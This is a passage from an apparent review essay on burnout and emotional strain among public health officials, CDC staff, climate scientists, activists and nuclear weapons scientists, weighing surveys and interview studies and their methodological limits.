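The database also includes 34 officials who had threatened to leave, or seemed likely to, but stayed. Harassment featured in 32 of those cases, a far higher share than among the people who left. Such a database can record a quiet retirement, but it includes officials who stayed only if their situation made news, usually because of abuse. The higher share is therefore not evidence that harassment makes officials stay. The database also includes 30 officials who had received threats to their own or their family's safety, of whom 10 left and 20 stayed.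 These figures can't be used to calculate how often threatened officials leave, because those who stayed without making news are missing.

Ward and colleagues therefore used a survey alongside the news reports. The national association of local health departments asked all 2,430 departments about harassment, and 583 (24 per cent) replied. Of these, 57 per cent reported some harassment of the department, its leaders or its staff, and 43 per cent said that it had targeted the leadership. Fifty-five leaders, or 9 per cent, had received direct threats to safety. Only 25 departments, about 4 per cent, said they had lost a leader because of political pressure or conflict. The most heavily harassed departments may have been more likely to reply, or too busy to do so, so these percentages could be too high or too low.

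Together, the two sources suggest that most threatened officials stayed at least through the first ten months. Ward and colleagues warn against assuming that fear for their safety explains most resignations. Officials also said that politicians ignored their expertise and that they had to defend rules they had not always had the authority to decide. Their departments were underfunded, and one phrase used to describe them was "matchsticks and Scotch tape". Many felt torn between what they believed they should do and what they were able to do, which is close to moral distress, and protection from threats would not have kept officials who left mainly for that reason.

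However, there is no comparison with an ordinary year, and turnover among top officials was probably high before the pandemic. Of the 51 state officials in the database, 36 had held their posts for five years or less.

### From the pandemic to 2026

Intentions to stay improved after the worst of the pandemic. In the 2024 PH WINS, which nearly 57,000 people answered, 75 per cent planned to stay at their agency for the next year (de Beaumont Foundation). Burnout was still common, and 71 per cent reported at least one symptom, while 20 per cent reported near-constant symptoms. More than half of the workforce had been at their agencies for five years or less, so many had joined during or after the pandemic.

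In March 2026 the de Beaumont Foundation resurveyed a sample of the people who had answered in 2024, and 4,827 of 13,486 replied. The *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026) reports that 35 per cent of respondents said their burnout had got worse since 2024, as did 47 per cent of those aged 35 or under. Nearly half said outside politics was harming their unit's work, and 41 per cent reported a worse budget.

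Yet about one in four respondents still planned to leave within a year, the same share as in 2024, and at least three-quarters were as satisfied with their jobs, units and organisations as before, or more so. But among those planning to leave, 42 per cent intended to take a job outside public health, up from 36 per cent, and 22 per cent gave job instability as a top reason, twice the share in 2024. The follow-up probably missed many people who had already left, so the 2024 workforce may have fared somewhat worse than these answers suggest.

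PH WINS covers state and local staff, but CDC staff have also faced the kind of violence that officials who received threats had feared. On 8 August 2025, a gunman fired more than 180 shots into the agency's Atlanta headquarters and killed a police officer before killing himself. No CDC employee was injured. The gunman had left documents blaming the COVID-19 vaccine for making him depressed and suicidal (CBS News). Haslett and Kekatos (2025), in *1 week after deadly shooting at CDC*, report that the shots hit six buildings and forced hundreds of people into lockdown, and that some employees already felt the President and the health secretary had moved on.

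After the CDC shooting, federal health workers asked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., for more protection (Michigan Public's *After the CDC shooting, federal workers demand more protections from RFK Jr* (2025)). Two weeks after the shooting, the agency confirmed that it would lay off more than 600 people who had been on leave since earlier in the year. GPB (2025), Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that many staff felt unsupported, though one health communicator said the shooting had motivated colleagues to share their science with the public.

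A year later, staff were still shaken and angry at how their leaders had responded, according to *'We're still in hell'* (Newhouse, 2026), an account carried by the Missouri television station KQ2. It is based on interviews with seven current and former employees who had been on campus that day or dealt with the aftermath. They described lasting trauma and said many staff still felt unsafe at work and undermined by Kennedy. Seven interviews cannot show how common this is among thousands of staff. But the interviewees' accounts include a sense of betrayal, as in moral injury, which better locks and more guards would not address.

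The CDC has lost about 30 per cent of its workforce, according to a union-backed count in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* (2026). The count combines dismissals with retirements and resignations, so it is even weaker evidence of distress than the state and local records. A few people's reasons for leaving are public. For example, Demetre Daskalakis, who ran the CDC's centre for immunisation and respiratory diseases, resigned in solidarity with Susan Monarez, the director at the time of the shooting. Most of the others gave no such explanation. In October 2026 the CDC was still behind other health agencies in hiring replacements (ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026)).

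The next month the CDC's new director, Erica Schwartz, acknowledged that employees' trust was at an "all-time low". In the same remarks, she misidentified the officer who had died defending the building, a mistake staff had heard before (Heckman, 2026, *CDC director acknowledges employee trust is at an 'all-time low'*).

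## Letters and interviews with climate scientists

In letters and interviews, climate scientists have described how they feel about their subject and how they keep going. The best-known collection of letters began in 2014, when Joe Duggan, a science communicator at the Australian National University, emailed researchers to ask how climate change made them feel. He published the replies, most of them handwritten, on a website called Is This How You Feel? and exhibited them in galleries. Katrin Meissner, now director of a climate research centre at the University of New South Wales, was one of the first to answer. According to *I'm profoundly sad, I feel guilty* (2020), she wrote that climate change made her sad and scared her "more than anything else", and Duggan was struck by how "unscience-y" her letter was.

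About five years later, Duggan put the same question to some of the original writers, and 23 of them sent a second letter. Duggan reports in *Climate anxiety is real* that many contributors said nobody had ever asked them how they felt about climate change.

### Counting emotions in the letters

To count emotions, researchers first code the letters by labelling passages with the feelings they express, such as "frustrated" or "hope", and then add up the labels. The psychologist Susan Clayton, who helped develop the climate anxiety scale used in the Chilean survey, analysed 43 letters in *Mental health risk and resilience among climate scientists* (2018). Wang, Leviston and colleagues (2018) analysed 44, nearly the same set, in *Emotions predict policy support*. Duggan, Haddaway and Badullovich (2021) had 73 in *Climate emotions*, made up of 50 first letters and 23 second letters. The table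 takes its figures for Clayton and for Duggan's team from *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress*.

| Analysis | Letters | Most frequent painful emotions | Mentions of hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton | 43 | Frustration 13, concern 11, sadness 9 | 11 |
| Wang and colleagues | 44 | Frustration 16 | 21 |
| Duggan and colleagues | 73 | Fear 69, anger 49 | 48 in first letters, probably 71 in all |

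Wang's team read almost the same letters as Clayton but counted hope nearly twice as often. They may have differed on whether a sentence like "I hope governments will act" expresses hope or only a wish.

Vocabulary also affects the totals. One writer quoted by Grist reported being exasperated, frustrated, anxious and perplexed within a few lines, which a coder could count as four painful emotions or as one. Duggan and colleagues found that writers had many words for painful feelings and few for pleasant ones, mainly "hope". The 69 mentions of fear therefore don't mean 69 scientists were afraid. It seems safe to say that painful emotions outnumbered pleasant ones in the full collection and that hope was the most common pleasant one. The order of frustration, fear and anger, however, depends a good deal on the coder.

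Wang and colleagues also compared the scientists with 94 psychology students. The students mostly gave opinions about whether climate change was real and who should act, while the scientists wrote about what they feared losing, such as the planet (20 mentions) and the prospects of future generations (19). Wang's team argues that people care about the things climate change threatens rather than climate change itself. Part of the difference arose because Duggan had asked the scientists more explicitly for their feelings. But when Wang's team gave 205 members of the public a clearer request, opinions were still the most common answer. A fairer comparison would include the scientists who ignored Duggan's email, who may have had less to say about their feelings.

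### First and second letters

Fear and anger came up more often in the second letters. The Bath reviewers suggest that these feelings grow with time or that people get better at noticing and reporting them. Events may also explain the change. In her second letter, on the project's page *ITHYF5*, Meissner welcomed the Paris Agreement and the public awareness that the activist Greta Thunberg had raised, but wrote that countries' targets were too weak to meet the agreed limits on warming.

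The Bath reviewers write that mentions of hope rose from 48 among first-time contributors to 71 "by" the second letters. The 71 is probably a running total, which would mean the 23 second letters contain 23 mentions, or about one per letter, the same rate as before. If all 71 came from the second letters, they would average about three mentions each, which is hard to square with Duggan's finding that painful emotions were much more frequent in both sets.

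The kind of hope did change. Duggan and his co-authors distinguish "logical hope", which rests on progress the writer has seen, from "wishful hope", a desire for change that usually accompanies bleak statements about the present. A scientist who is hopeful because solar power is spreading has logical hope, while one who expects the worst but longs for governments to act has wishful hope. Logical hope was less common in the second letters. Counting the word "hope" would have missed this change, and an employer who hears a scientist say "I still have hope" might misjudge how that person is doing. Nobody has tested whether either kind protects people from burnout, and 23 letters are too few to show a general trend.

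The scientists also knew that the public would read their letters. Wang and colleagues noticed that hope tended to appear at the end, where writers wanted to finish on a positive note, so some of it may have been expressed out of politeness. Hope also depended on what the writer thought of people. Those who believed that humanity solves its problems were hopeful, while one more pessimistic writer was bothered less by global warming than by "what it is revealing about humans".

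### Two interview studies

Head and Harada (2017), in *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain*, interviewed Australian climate scientists about their "emotional labour", the effort of managing one's feelings as a job requires. The scientists emphasised their detachment, suppressed painful emotions, joked and switched off from work. Head and Harada trace these habits to the norms of science, the strength of climate change denial in Australia, and the scientists' wish to protect themselves and their families.

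Renouf (2021), in *Making sense of climate change*, interviewed 16 people in 12 countries, including Botswana, Fiji, India and Pakistan. The group included an environmental economist and an environmental worker as well as climate scientists. All had at least ten years' experience, and thirteen had contributed to IPCC reports. The Bath reviewers point out that the interviews coincided with bushfires in Australia, which may have affected the answers. Renouf also mentions the fire season, but he finished the interviews in May 2019, before the much larger fires of the following summer, and most of his interviewees lived outside Australia.

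The 16 scientists Renouf interviewed described sadness, rage, anxiety and grief, and all but two felt personally vulnerable to climate change. One mother of four was considering buying a home in Canada because she expected heat and drought to make Spain unlivable. When Renouf asked how they felt about the effects on humanity, only three mentioned hope without prompting. When he asked directly, most could give reasons for hope, such as the school strikes, new technology and human ingenuity. Hope was more prominent in Duggan's letters, perhaps because scientists write more cheerfully for the public than they speak in confidence. But Renouf asked about damage and Duggan asked about climate change in general, so the contrast may be due as much to the wording of the questions.

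### How the scientists cope

Many climate scientists keep their work apart from their private lives. The Bath reviewers quote one of them, Dave Reay, who wrote that weather patterns that delight him as a researcher "chill my spine as a human being". The division often extends to the family. One of Renouf's interviewees admitted being more honest about the future with his students than with his own adult children. This may spare the children some worry, but it leaves him with fewer people to talk to.

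Another method is to avoid dwelling on the consequences. One scientist in Head and Harada's study doubted that they would be "in very good shape" if they thought about climate change all the time. Another compared it to death, which everyone knows is coming but few people think about every day. In The Conversation's *Here's how climate social scientists are finding their way*, the social scientist Cristina Yuma Aoki Inoue said that thinking too much about the future makes her desperate.

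Some of this is deliberate and some is habit. An expert with 30 years in the field told Renouf he had thought about the threat for so long that he no longer took it as personally as other people do. That fits the Chilean survey, in which long-serving researchers were less anxious. Another interviewee said you can't think about it every second, but warned that "you start to just push it away". Kimberley Miner, a climate scientist quoted in the Bath review, used time away from climate news to recommit herself to saving what can still be saved.

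Dark humour helps climate scientists cope with both the science and the attacks on it. Reay cites "we are going to need a bigger boat", a line from the film *Jaws* that they apply to rising seas. According to the Bath reviewers, the joke lets people acknowledge a serious threat without becoming upset. They also report that scientists considered this "graveyard humour" essential for coping with relentless criticism from politicians and the media.

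Some climate scientists also enjoy the science. One scientist in Head and Harada's study had entered the field because it was "a really interesting science problem", and others called their work cool or fascinating. Some felt uneasy about this. A scientist in Wang's set of letters was curious about what would happen next and sometimes felt guilty about it. Still, enjoyment of the work is a resource that nurses and aid workers may have less of, since few people find emergencies such as famines interesting in the same way.

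Some scientists cope by acting on the problem. Miner thinks the best treatment for climate grief is knowing that you have helped to cut emissions or prepare people for the effects. The Lithuanian experts whom Jovarauskaite and Böhm surveyed also preferred to work on solutions rather than explore their feelings. This can go too far when scientists expect themselves to live without a carbon footprint, a standard they will keep failing to meet. The Bath reviewers call this "climate perfectionism".

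Acceptance is the rarest coping method in these studies. One academic told Renouf that "we have lost" and that the climate will now change for thousands of years. She called her feeling "submission" and said that letting go of the fight had relieved some of her tension. The Bath reviewers see this as a possible example of radical acceptance, in which a person stops wishing reality were different but keeps acting on their values. It could also be resignation, which they associate with hopelessness and more distress. What she did next would show which it was, but Renouf does not report whether she worked less hard afterwards. The reviewers also write as if several scientists had described this feeling, but Renouf heard it from only one.

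### The dispute over emotional distancing

Separating work from home life and not dwelling on the future are both forms of emotional distancing, which means keeping feelings about a threat apart from the work on it. Climate scientists disagree about whether this is wise.

The best evidence for emotional restraint is Head and Harada's finding that suppressing thoughts of the consequences enabled scientists to persevere. The climate scientists Guilyardi and Masson-Delmotte (2019) also defend restraint, arguing that the quality of scientists' expertise does not depend on their state of mind, and that their main task in public is to explain the results of collective research and the risks of different emission paths, "not how they feel about it". Restraint also protects careers. Nadine Andrews, writing for Lancaster University (2018), observes with regret that showing emotion in a research report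 threatens a scholar's reputation for credibility and objectivity.

The argument became more heated in 2019, when a group of scientists published a letter calling the ideal of detachment a "pervasive illusion" and "dangerously misguided". spiked's *When climate scientists cry* (2019) objected that attention to scientists' "emotional trauma" encourages everyone to treat climate change as mainly an emotional matter. It also presented Head and Harada's study as disapproving of detachment, which is only half right. Head and Harada conclude that scientists need to acknowledge and discuss painful emotions, but they also credit suppressing emotions with keeping people at work.

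Critics of distancing believe it drains people. The Bath reviewers cite a theory that self-control uses up a limited resource, so constantly holding back feelings could lead to burnout. They also cite research linking suppressing emotion to low mood and earlier death. None of that research was on climate scientists, and the link with low mood could arise because people in a low mood hide their feelings more.

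A second complaint is that distancing silences colleagues. One scientist in Head and Harada's study said that anyone who gets down about the attacks on their field is "no longer a climate scientist". In a department where people believe that, a struggling junior researcher has good reason to keep quiet. Several of Renouf's interviewees thanked him for the conversation, and some said they had voiced thoughts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. For this reason, Duggan and his co-authors want more places where people can talk without being judged. Distance may also be impractical during fieldwork. A scientist quoted in Nature's *Who will protect us from seeing the world's largest rainforest burn?* said that detaching was not an option, because researchers have to be there to measure the destruction.

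The critics also think that a calm tone misleads the public about the danger. This was central to a dispute in 2024, after IPCC authors and editors told the *Guardian* about their fear and despair and some were mocked for it. Three experts, including Lisa Schipper of the University of Bonn and Shobha Maharaj of the University of Fiji, replied with a comment article in *Nature Climate Change*, hoping to start a discussion about how experts can best convey urgency. In *We have emotions too* (2024), Maharaj says that pretending to be a "robot" is bad science, because science has to take everything into account. Schipper says in the same article that no science is free of bias and that researchers must take steps to keep theirs from taking over. She adds that caring about the people and places they study helps scientists keep going.

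Maharaj's argument seems weaker than Schipper's, because a scientist's feelings about a drought are not evidence about rainfall, whereas admitting to a bias makes it easier to guard against. Guilyardi and Masson-Delmotte's argument also supports the opposite side, because if expertise does not depend on a scientist's state of mind, a scientist who admits to being frightened is no less expert.

### Testing the claims

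In *Narratives of hope and concern?*, van Eck and van der Meer (2025) tested the claim about credibility by randomly assigning 882 Americans to read one of six versions of a blog post by an invented Professor Wilson. Wilson was optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about the future, and he either gave facts about heatwaves or told a story about one that had closed his children's school. Some of the wording drew on themes from scientists' letters about their feelings.

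Readers rated the scientist's credibility at 5.02 out of 7 when he was optimistic, 5.01 when he was pessimistic and 4.86 when he was neutral, differences small enough to be due to chance. In the personal story, they found him more credible when he was optimistic (5.18) than when he was neutral (4.70). Van Eck and van der Meer advise scientists to stay neutral when presenting facts, but tone made no significant difference to his credibility in the factual posts. Better support for their advice is that readers of those posts were more willing to take climate action when he was neutral (4.24) than when he was optimistic (3.77).

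The fear of losing public credibility therefore looks exaggerated, at least for a single blog post. But the experiment doesn't clearly support the critics either. Readers found pessimistic posts more emotionally intense, but they did not see climate change as a greater risk or become more willing to act. If a calm tone misled the public about the danger, perceived risk would probably have differed between the posts. The experiment also didn't test the reactions of colleagues, whom scientists may fear most. The public might also react differently to a scientist who repeatedly wept on television.

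The effect of distancing on scientists is harder to settle, partly because the two sides often mean different things by the word. Choosing not to think about sea levels over dinner is different from feeling desperate and hiding it, and the research that links suppression to low mood is mostly about hiding feelings. A scientist could stay composed in interviews, rarely think about the future at home and still confide in a friend, so both sides could be right about different habits.

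Deciding the matter would require a cohort study. Researchers could recruit climate scientists early in their careers and ask separately how often they put the subject aside, how often they hide what they feel, and whether they have anyone to talk to. They would then measure sleep, exhaustion and distress every year, and track those who leave the field. They would need to measure distress at the start, because people who feel little distress will find it easy to put the subject aside, and may stay well because of their low distress rather than the distancing. Tracking those who leave is just as important, because interviews with working scientists miss people who left after distancing failed. Comparing departments where people talk openly with departments where they don't would help test the claim about silence.

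No study has yet followed the two styles over time. Duggan's second letters come closest, because they come from the same people as the first, but nobody recorded how those people coped in between. The Bath reviewers call for research on the long-term benefits and harms of suppressing emotion.

Their review included only 18 publications, few of which had original data. All the studies came from rich Western countries, although some of Renouf's interviewees lived elsewhere. The definition of a climate scientist also varied. Head and Harada recruited only from the earth sciences, physics and mathematics, while the Lithuanian survey included social scientists and humanities scholars.

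The Bath reviewers found no sign of specific mental health problems among climate scientists. This is weak reassurance, because the papers they reviewed mostly recorded what scientists said they felt and hardly examined whether they were ill. The Chilean questionnaire, published a year later, is better evidence that most researchers can still function. The reviewers want future studies to measure sleep, appetite and motivation, which scientists are unlikely to mention in a letter meant for an exhibition.

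## Interviews with activists who burned out and activists who stayed

Interviews with working climate scientists miss the people who gave up, whereas for the best-known interviews with activists, researchers chose only people who had burned out. Paul Gorski, an American activist and education researcher, and his colleagues conducted many of these activist studies. They define burnout as stress so debilitating that a once-committed activist has to cut back or stop, which is more drastic than a high score on the Maslach inventory.

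### What burned-out activists blamed

In 2015 Gorski and Cher Chen, both then at George Mason University, published interviews with 22 American social justice and human rights activists. They write in their abstract, reprinted in GEO's *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*, that the internal culture of movements hastens burnout. One participant called it a "culture of martyrdom".

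According to George Mason University's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (2016), 77 per cent of the participants attributed illnesses to burnout. The university says there were 30 participants, so the 77 per cent could be 17 people or 23. One had caught pneumonia twice, and two blamed the stress of activism for their cancer. These are the activists' own explanations, and they can't know whether they would have fallen ill anyway.

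Gorski later interviewed 30 racial justice activists, who blamed burnout on their own temperament and emotional investment, the persistence of racism, backlash from opponents, and the way activists treated one another. Gorski, Lopresti-Goodman and Rising also interviewed 17 American animal rights activists, and sorted the causes of burnout into psychological factors, the culture of organisations and the movement, and infighting and marginalisation. Backlash from opponents is not one of their main categories.

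Infighting seems to hurt partly because it comes as a surprise. In *Racism, whiteness, and burnout in antiracism movements*, Gorski and Erakat (2019) report that the racial justice activists had expected hostility from opponents and knew that they tended to overwork. They were much more shocked by judgement and ego clashes on their own side, and often called this the main cause of their burnout. Insults from opponents can bring a group closer together, but activists insulted by their colleagues find it harder to turn to the group for comfort.

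Gorski and Erakat reanalysed the interviews with the 22 activists of colour among the 30. The activists said white colleagues held racist views, undermined their work, failed to act when needed, became defensive about race and took credit for their ideas. In the animal rights study, eight of the 13 women partly blamed sexism from men in the movement, according to Lady Freethinker, an animal advocacy site. Gorski had recruited the racial justice activists partly through the Facebook page of the White Privilege Conference. The page's followers are probably readier than most activists to see a quarrel with a white colleague in terms of race, though the activists he interviewed may still be right about their own cases.

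### Rest as betrayal

In a culture of self-sacrifice, people compare their own needs with the suffering they are trying to end. By that standard, an activist with flu never has a good enough reason to stay in bed, because a caged hen is worse off. Faunalytics' *No One’s Paying Me To Cry*, a summary of the animal rights study, reports that some participants' organisations discouraged sick leave on the grounds that the animals had it worse. Burnout could also be a source of pride. One participant compared the work to "shoveling the sidewalk during a blizzard".

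Gorski told Michigan Public (2020) that activists who take a break can feel "like a sellout". In VICE's *When Dismantling Power Dismantles You Instead*, he describes "almost a competition over who's going to work themselves to exhaustion".

Guilt also keeps people quiet. The Society Pages, a sociology site, summarises another study by Gorski and Chen, *Frayed all over*, in which education activists felt guilty even about discussing burnout. Nah's *Navigating mental and emotional wellbeing in risky forms of human rights activism* found that some leaders feared their movements would fall apart if they showed their own fears. When everyone hides their tiredness, each person sees colleagues who seem to be coping and may conclude that only they are weak.

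### Burning out from the inside

Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025), in *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, analysed interviews with five climate activists line by line to learn what burning out is like. All five had needed to stop or cut back for a time because of stress. Rose, a student (all names are pseudonyms), said her whole head was "just full of crisis". The activists felt that too few others would share the work, so refusing a task meant something urgent might not get done.

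They also had nobody to set a limit. Rose observed that activists are their own bosses and that no one tells them they have done enough. In Hazel's group, overwork was normal and people partly bragged about it. Colleagues offered to take over some of Hazel's tasks, but Hazel didn't want to hear it, explaining, "I somehow defined myself 100 percent by what I do." Sunny hid her exhaustion because she feared others would do too much to spare her, so activists can hide exhaustion out of consideration for others as well as shame.

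Resting was lonely for the activists because it cut them off from their friends. After missing meetings for weeks, Rose felt she had lost her friendships, since the group shared little except the work. Hazel went back after two months, partly to see the others again.

The breaking point often came suddenly. Sunny collapsed in the bathroom one night, and the hospital found nothing physically wrong. Hazel was already struggling when the city threatened to sue some of the group for millions, and then someone set fire to a hut at the protest camp with people inside. Beppo came back rested from a holiday but was exhausted again after one full day of work. He had begun to doubt the group's confrontational protests, and he described conviction as a counterweight to stress. His case suggests that a holiday may do little for someone who no longer believes in the work. He carried on as long as he thought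 nobody could replace him, and left once others could do the job.

### The missing comparison

Even if every burned-out activist described infighting, this would be informative about the causes of burnout only if activists who stayed well had experienced less of it. A researcher who interviews only people who burned out can't make that comparison.

Total commitment looks like a cause of burnout in the Austrian interviews, and Lord and colleagues advise activists against identifying too rigidly with their role. But for *When Ignoring the News and Going Hiking Can Help*, Driscoll interviewed 30 environmental activists in southern California who had kept going for at least ten years, and they talked in much the same way. One said, "This isn't a job. This is my life." Another said she had no choice but to fight. If people who last and people who burn out both feel like this, total commitment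 alone can't explain the difference.

The two groups also overlap. Most of the activists of colour in Gorski's study had at least 12 years' experience, more than Driscoll required to count someone as a long-term activist. Many people may burn out at some point in a long career and then carry on.

*Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* (Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 young climate volunteers in California, of whom 18 were still active and 17 had left at least three months earlier. Both groups answered the same questions about what kept them involved and what got in the way.

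| Mentioned in the interview | Still active (18) | Left (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle: burnout or overwork | 14 (78%) | 9 (53%) |
| Obstacle: disagreement with the group's strategy | 3 (17%) | 9 (53%) |
| Obstacle: lack of community | 3 (17%) | 8 (47%) |
| Obstacle: conflict between members | 0 | 5 (29%) |
| Reason for staying: training or mentoring | 10 (56%) | 2 (12%) |
| Reason for staying: self-care | 2 (11%) | 7 (41%) |

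The volunteers who were still active mentioned burnout more often than those who had left. Half of those who had left mentioned it, so someone who interviewed only them might have concluded that burnout drove them out. One active volunteer explained that when other people's commitment fluctuates, the most involved members take on more work and burn out.

Conflict between members came up only among people who had left, which fits Gorski's emphasis on infighting. But this finding comes from five people, and with 61 topics to compare, some large gaps will appear by chance. Castiglione and colleagues grouped the topics into broader factors before testing them, and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. They also included burnout in "collective efficacy", the belief that a group can make a difference, so they did not test burnout on its own.

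### Rationing news and spending time in nature

Driscoll asked his long-term activists what kept them going despite setbacks. All of them spent a lot of time in nature. One, Ellen, advised people to go to the places they love and said, "That's how people don't burn out."

Many also limited how much news they followed. One man tried not to let each day's headlines affect him, and a woman said she ignored whole groups of people, such as climate change deniers. Many said they became depressed and frustrated if they did not avoid such things. This resembles the emotional distancing of climate scientists, but activists can skip the headlines and still plant trees or organise a meeting, while climate scientists may find the bad news in their own data.

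The activists concentrated on what they could control. For Lance, an environmental scientist, that meant his own household. They also judged success over the long term. Sam, an environmental lawyer whose cases can last ten years, treats each one as a step in a process that nobody will finish in his lifetime. Others had built careers around the cause, like the architect who designs greener buildings, so earning a living no longer competed with activism for their time.

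Driscoll says he did not examine whether these habits make people persist. Activists who gave up may have gone hiking just as often. He also defined activism broadly enough to include a person's career and shopping choices, and his interviewees included a Hollywood actress, a yoga teacher and the head of an organic food company. Activism of this kind may be easier to sustain for ten years than blocking roads is for two. Cox criticises an earlier study for drawing general rules from peace activists in one small American town, and generalising from Driscoll's findings calls for the same caution.

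### Staying in or leaving Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion (XR) is a climate movement that peacefully breaks laws, such as by blocking roads, to force governments to act. For *Remaining in or leaving climate activism* (2025), Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues interviewed 13 current and 13 former members in Sweden. The current members had been involved for two and a half years on average, while the former members had left after about 17 months.

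Eklöf and colleagues identify six barriers: not fitting in or finding a role, conflict, doubts about impact, unclear decision-making in a group without formal leaders, burnout from activism, and stress from outside it. Strong social ties, a pragmatic view of impact, moral conviction, and ways of managing stress helped people stay.

Both groups doubted that the protests worked, but they dealt with the doubt differently. Some former members had hoped for mass mobilisation and lost faith when the protests stopped growing. Current members counted smaller gains, such as raising awareness, or expected a sudden change after a long struggle. Some felt obliged to act whatever the result. Castiglione and colleagues describe a similar attitude as "active hope", a term from Joanna Macy, who ran workshops on despair. Having friends in the group was not enough to keep people who had joined mainly to get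 results.

A pragmatic view can also keep people committed to a failing tactic. Eklöf and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that sceptics who leave to try something else may help the wider movement. Three of the former members had continued their climate work in party politics or journalism, so it would be wrong to count everyone who leaves as burned out.

Current members valued XR's check-in rounds, in which everyone says at the start of a meeting how they feel and how much they have taken on. One member easily felt ashamed of having accepted too much and found it comforting that the others did not blame them. The practice directly counters the culture of self-sacrifice by making it acceptable to refuse a task. But it was evidently not enough for everyone, since the former members had belonged to the same organisation. One former member who felt harassed said that XR was designed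 to attract many people within six months, not to last for years and handle conflicts. In another case, outside mediators arrived too late.

The timing may also have affected the results. On average, the former members had left about two years before the interviews in early 2022, near the start of the pandemic. Face-to-face meetings stopped and working groups dissolved, and some former members gave this as the reason they left. The interviews also depend on memory, and people may give neater reasons for a past decision than they had at the time.

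### The claim that 50 to 60 per cent of activists burn out

Lord and colleagues repeat an estimate that burnout affects 50 to 60 per cent of activists in social movements, citing *Frayed all over*, Gorski and Chen's study of education activists who had burned out. Gorski and Chen chose their interviewees because they had burned out, so the interviews can't show how common burnout is among activists in general.

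A similar number does appear in Gorski's later work. VICE reports that he had interviewed more than a hundred further activists, and that roughly half of those who reported burnout had left their movements for good. The popular claim probably arose when someone mistook a share of burned-out activists for a share of all activists. Exactly how this happened is uncertain, because the VICE article appeared after *Frayed all over*.

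The difference is large. If a hypothetical 20 of every 100 activists burn out and half of those leave, burnout drives out 10 of every 100. Gorski's figure of one half is also unreliable, because people who have left for good are harder to find through activist networks and so may be missing from his interviews.

Other figures of about this size measure different things. In a study of student activists that Lord and colleagues cite, 60 per cent said activism had harmed their psychological well-being, which is a much broader complaint than burnout. In Castiglione's sample, 66 per cent named burnout or overwork as an obstacle, but most of those people were still active.

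Faunalytics' *The State Of Animal Advocacy In The U.S. & Canada* found that most animal advocates are satisfied with most aspects of their work. This is hard to reconcile with most of them being burned out, though people can like their work and still be exhausted by it.

A standard questionnaire is a better way to measure burnout, but it doesn't solve the problem of whom to ask. *Burnout among disability activists in England* (Adwan-Kamara, Fialho and colleagues, 2026) used one to survey 134 disabled people who campaign on disability. They were more exhausted than disengaged, and their own judgement of how burned out they were closely matched their scores. The researchers recruited a convenience sample through organisations and networks, and nobody knows how many disability activists there are in England. The open online survey received 945 completed responses, most of which the researchers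 discarded as the work of automated accounts.

The 50 to 60 per cent figure therefore has no sound basis, and people should stop repeating it. Finding the true rate would take a cohort study of everyone who joined a group in a given year, including those who stopped answering emails after a month.

### The dispute over self-care

Activists disagree about whether self-care (rest, exercise, hobbies, therapy and learning to say no) is the answer to burnout. Its supporters can point to the long-term activists Driscoll studied, and to the XR members who take breaks because they expect the struggle to last for decades. One of Castiglione's active volunteers said it had helped to skip meetings without feeling sorry. Gorski himself found that activists used yoga, meditation and tai chi to cope, though only a trial can show whether these practices help.

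Critics reply that self-care makes individuals responsible for a movement's failings. Gorski told Lady Freethinker that most of what was burning out the activists he mentored "can't be resolved with self-care", citing racism, sexism and awful working conditions. If an organisation responds to a complaint about bullying by recommending meditation, it gives the victim another task without stopping the bullying.

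Some of the critics' evidence is fairly good. Lord and colleagues cite a study that found knowing about self-care was not enough to prevent mental health problems among queer student activists of colour. Nah found that human rights activists mostly coped in private and that relatively few of their organisations had adopted well-being practices. Self-care can also cost money. One organiser in the VICE article recovered by spending three weeks in Spain, which many activists could not afford.

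Other evidence is weaker than it looks. In Castiglione's interviews, people who had left mentioned self-care nearly four times as often as those who stayed. This doesn't show that self-care fails, because people tend to take it up when they are already struggling. Driscoll's activists did not mention organisations when they described what protected them, and he takes this as a sign that organisations had failed. But he had asked what kept *them* going, a question likely to draw personal answers.

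Few people defend either position in its pure form. Gorski says self-care can "soften the blow", but changing how movements treat people matters most. Cox wants individual change as well as structural change. In practice, they disagree mainly about where a group with little time and money should start.

The remedy should depend on what is wearing people down. Rest would not have stopped the harassment that drove one member out of XR. Hazel's colleagues offered to share the work, but Hazel refused, so a kinder group was not enough. Another former XR member knew the danger of burnout but ignored it because the work was so exhilarating. Neither a holiday nor a better-run meeting would remove the discrimination that the English disability activists named as the main cause of their burnout.

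A group that treats rest as betrayal probably has to change before advising its members to rest, because people who feel guilty about resting are unlikely to follow that advice. Check-in rounds are an easy way to begin. Groups also need someone with the authority to deal with a bully, which may be harder to arrange in a movement without formal leaders.

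## Fieldwork inside nuclear weapons laboratories

Psychologists have hardly ever given clinical questionnaires to nuclear weapons scientists, so there are no rates of depression or burnout to compare with those for aid workers. The main evidence comes from outsiders who spent months or years among the people who design the weapons or plan their use.

### Gusterson at Livermore

In the early 1980s, while campaigning against nuclear weapons in San Francisco, Hugh Gusterson debated a weapons designer at a high school. Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, reports that Gusterson was shocked to find he liked the man. In 1987, by then a graduate student in anthropology, Gusterson moved to Livermore, California, home to one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

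*Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* describes how Gusterson did fieldwork at a nuclear weapons laboratory without a security clearance, which meant he could eat in its cafeteria but go no further. One designer spent three hours recounting his life to Gusterson and then gave him the names of five colleagues, who passed on more names. Gusterson also shared houses with three laboratory employees, went to church on Sundays and joined teams in the laboratory's sports league. The fieldwork took about two and a half years and led to his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

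Asking each person to recommend others is a practical way into a closed community, but people tend to recommend colleagues who will make a good impression. Meeting scientists in Livermore's bars also probably missed those who had left in disgust.

More of the scientists were liberals than conservatives, though Gusterson had expected right-wing Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War, and about 70 per cent were active Christians. Few said they had joined to design bombs. They talked instead about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the supercomputers.

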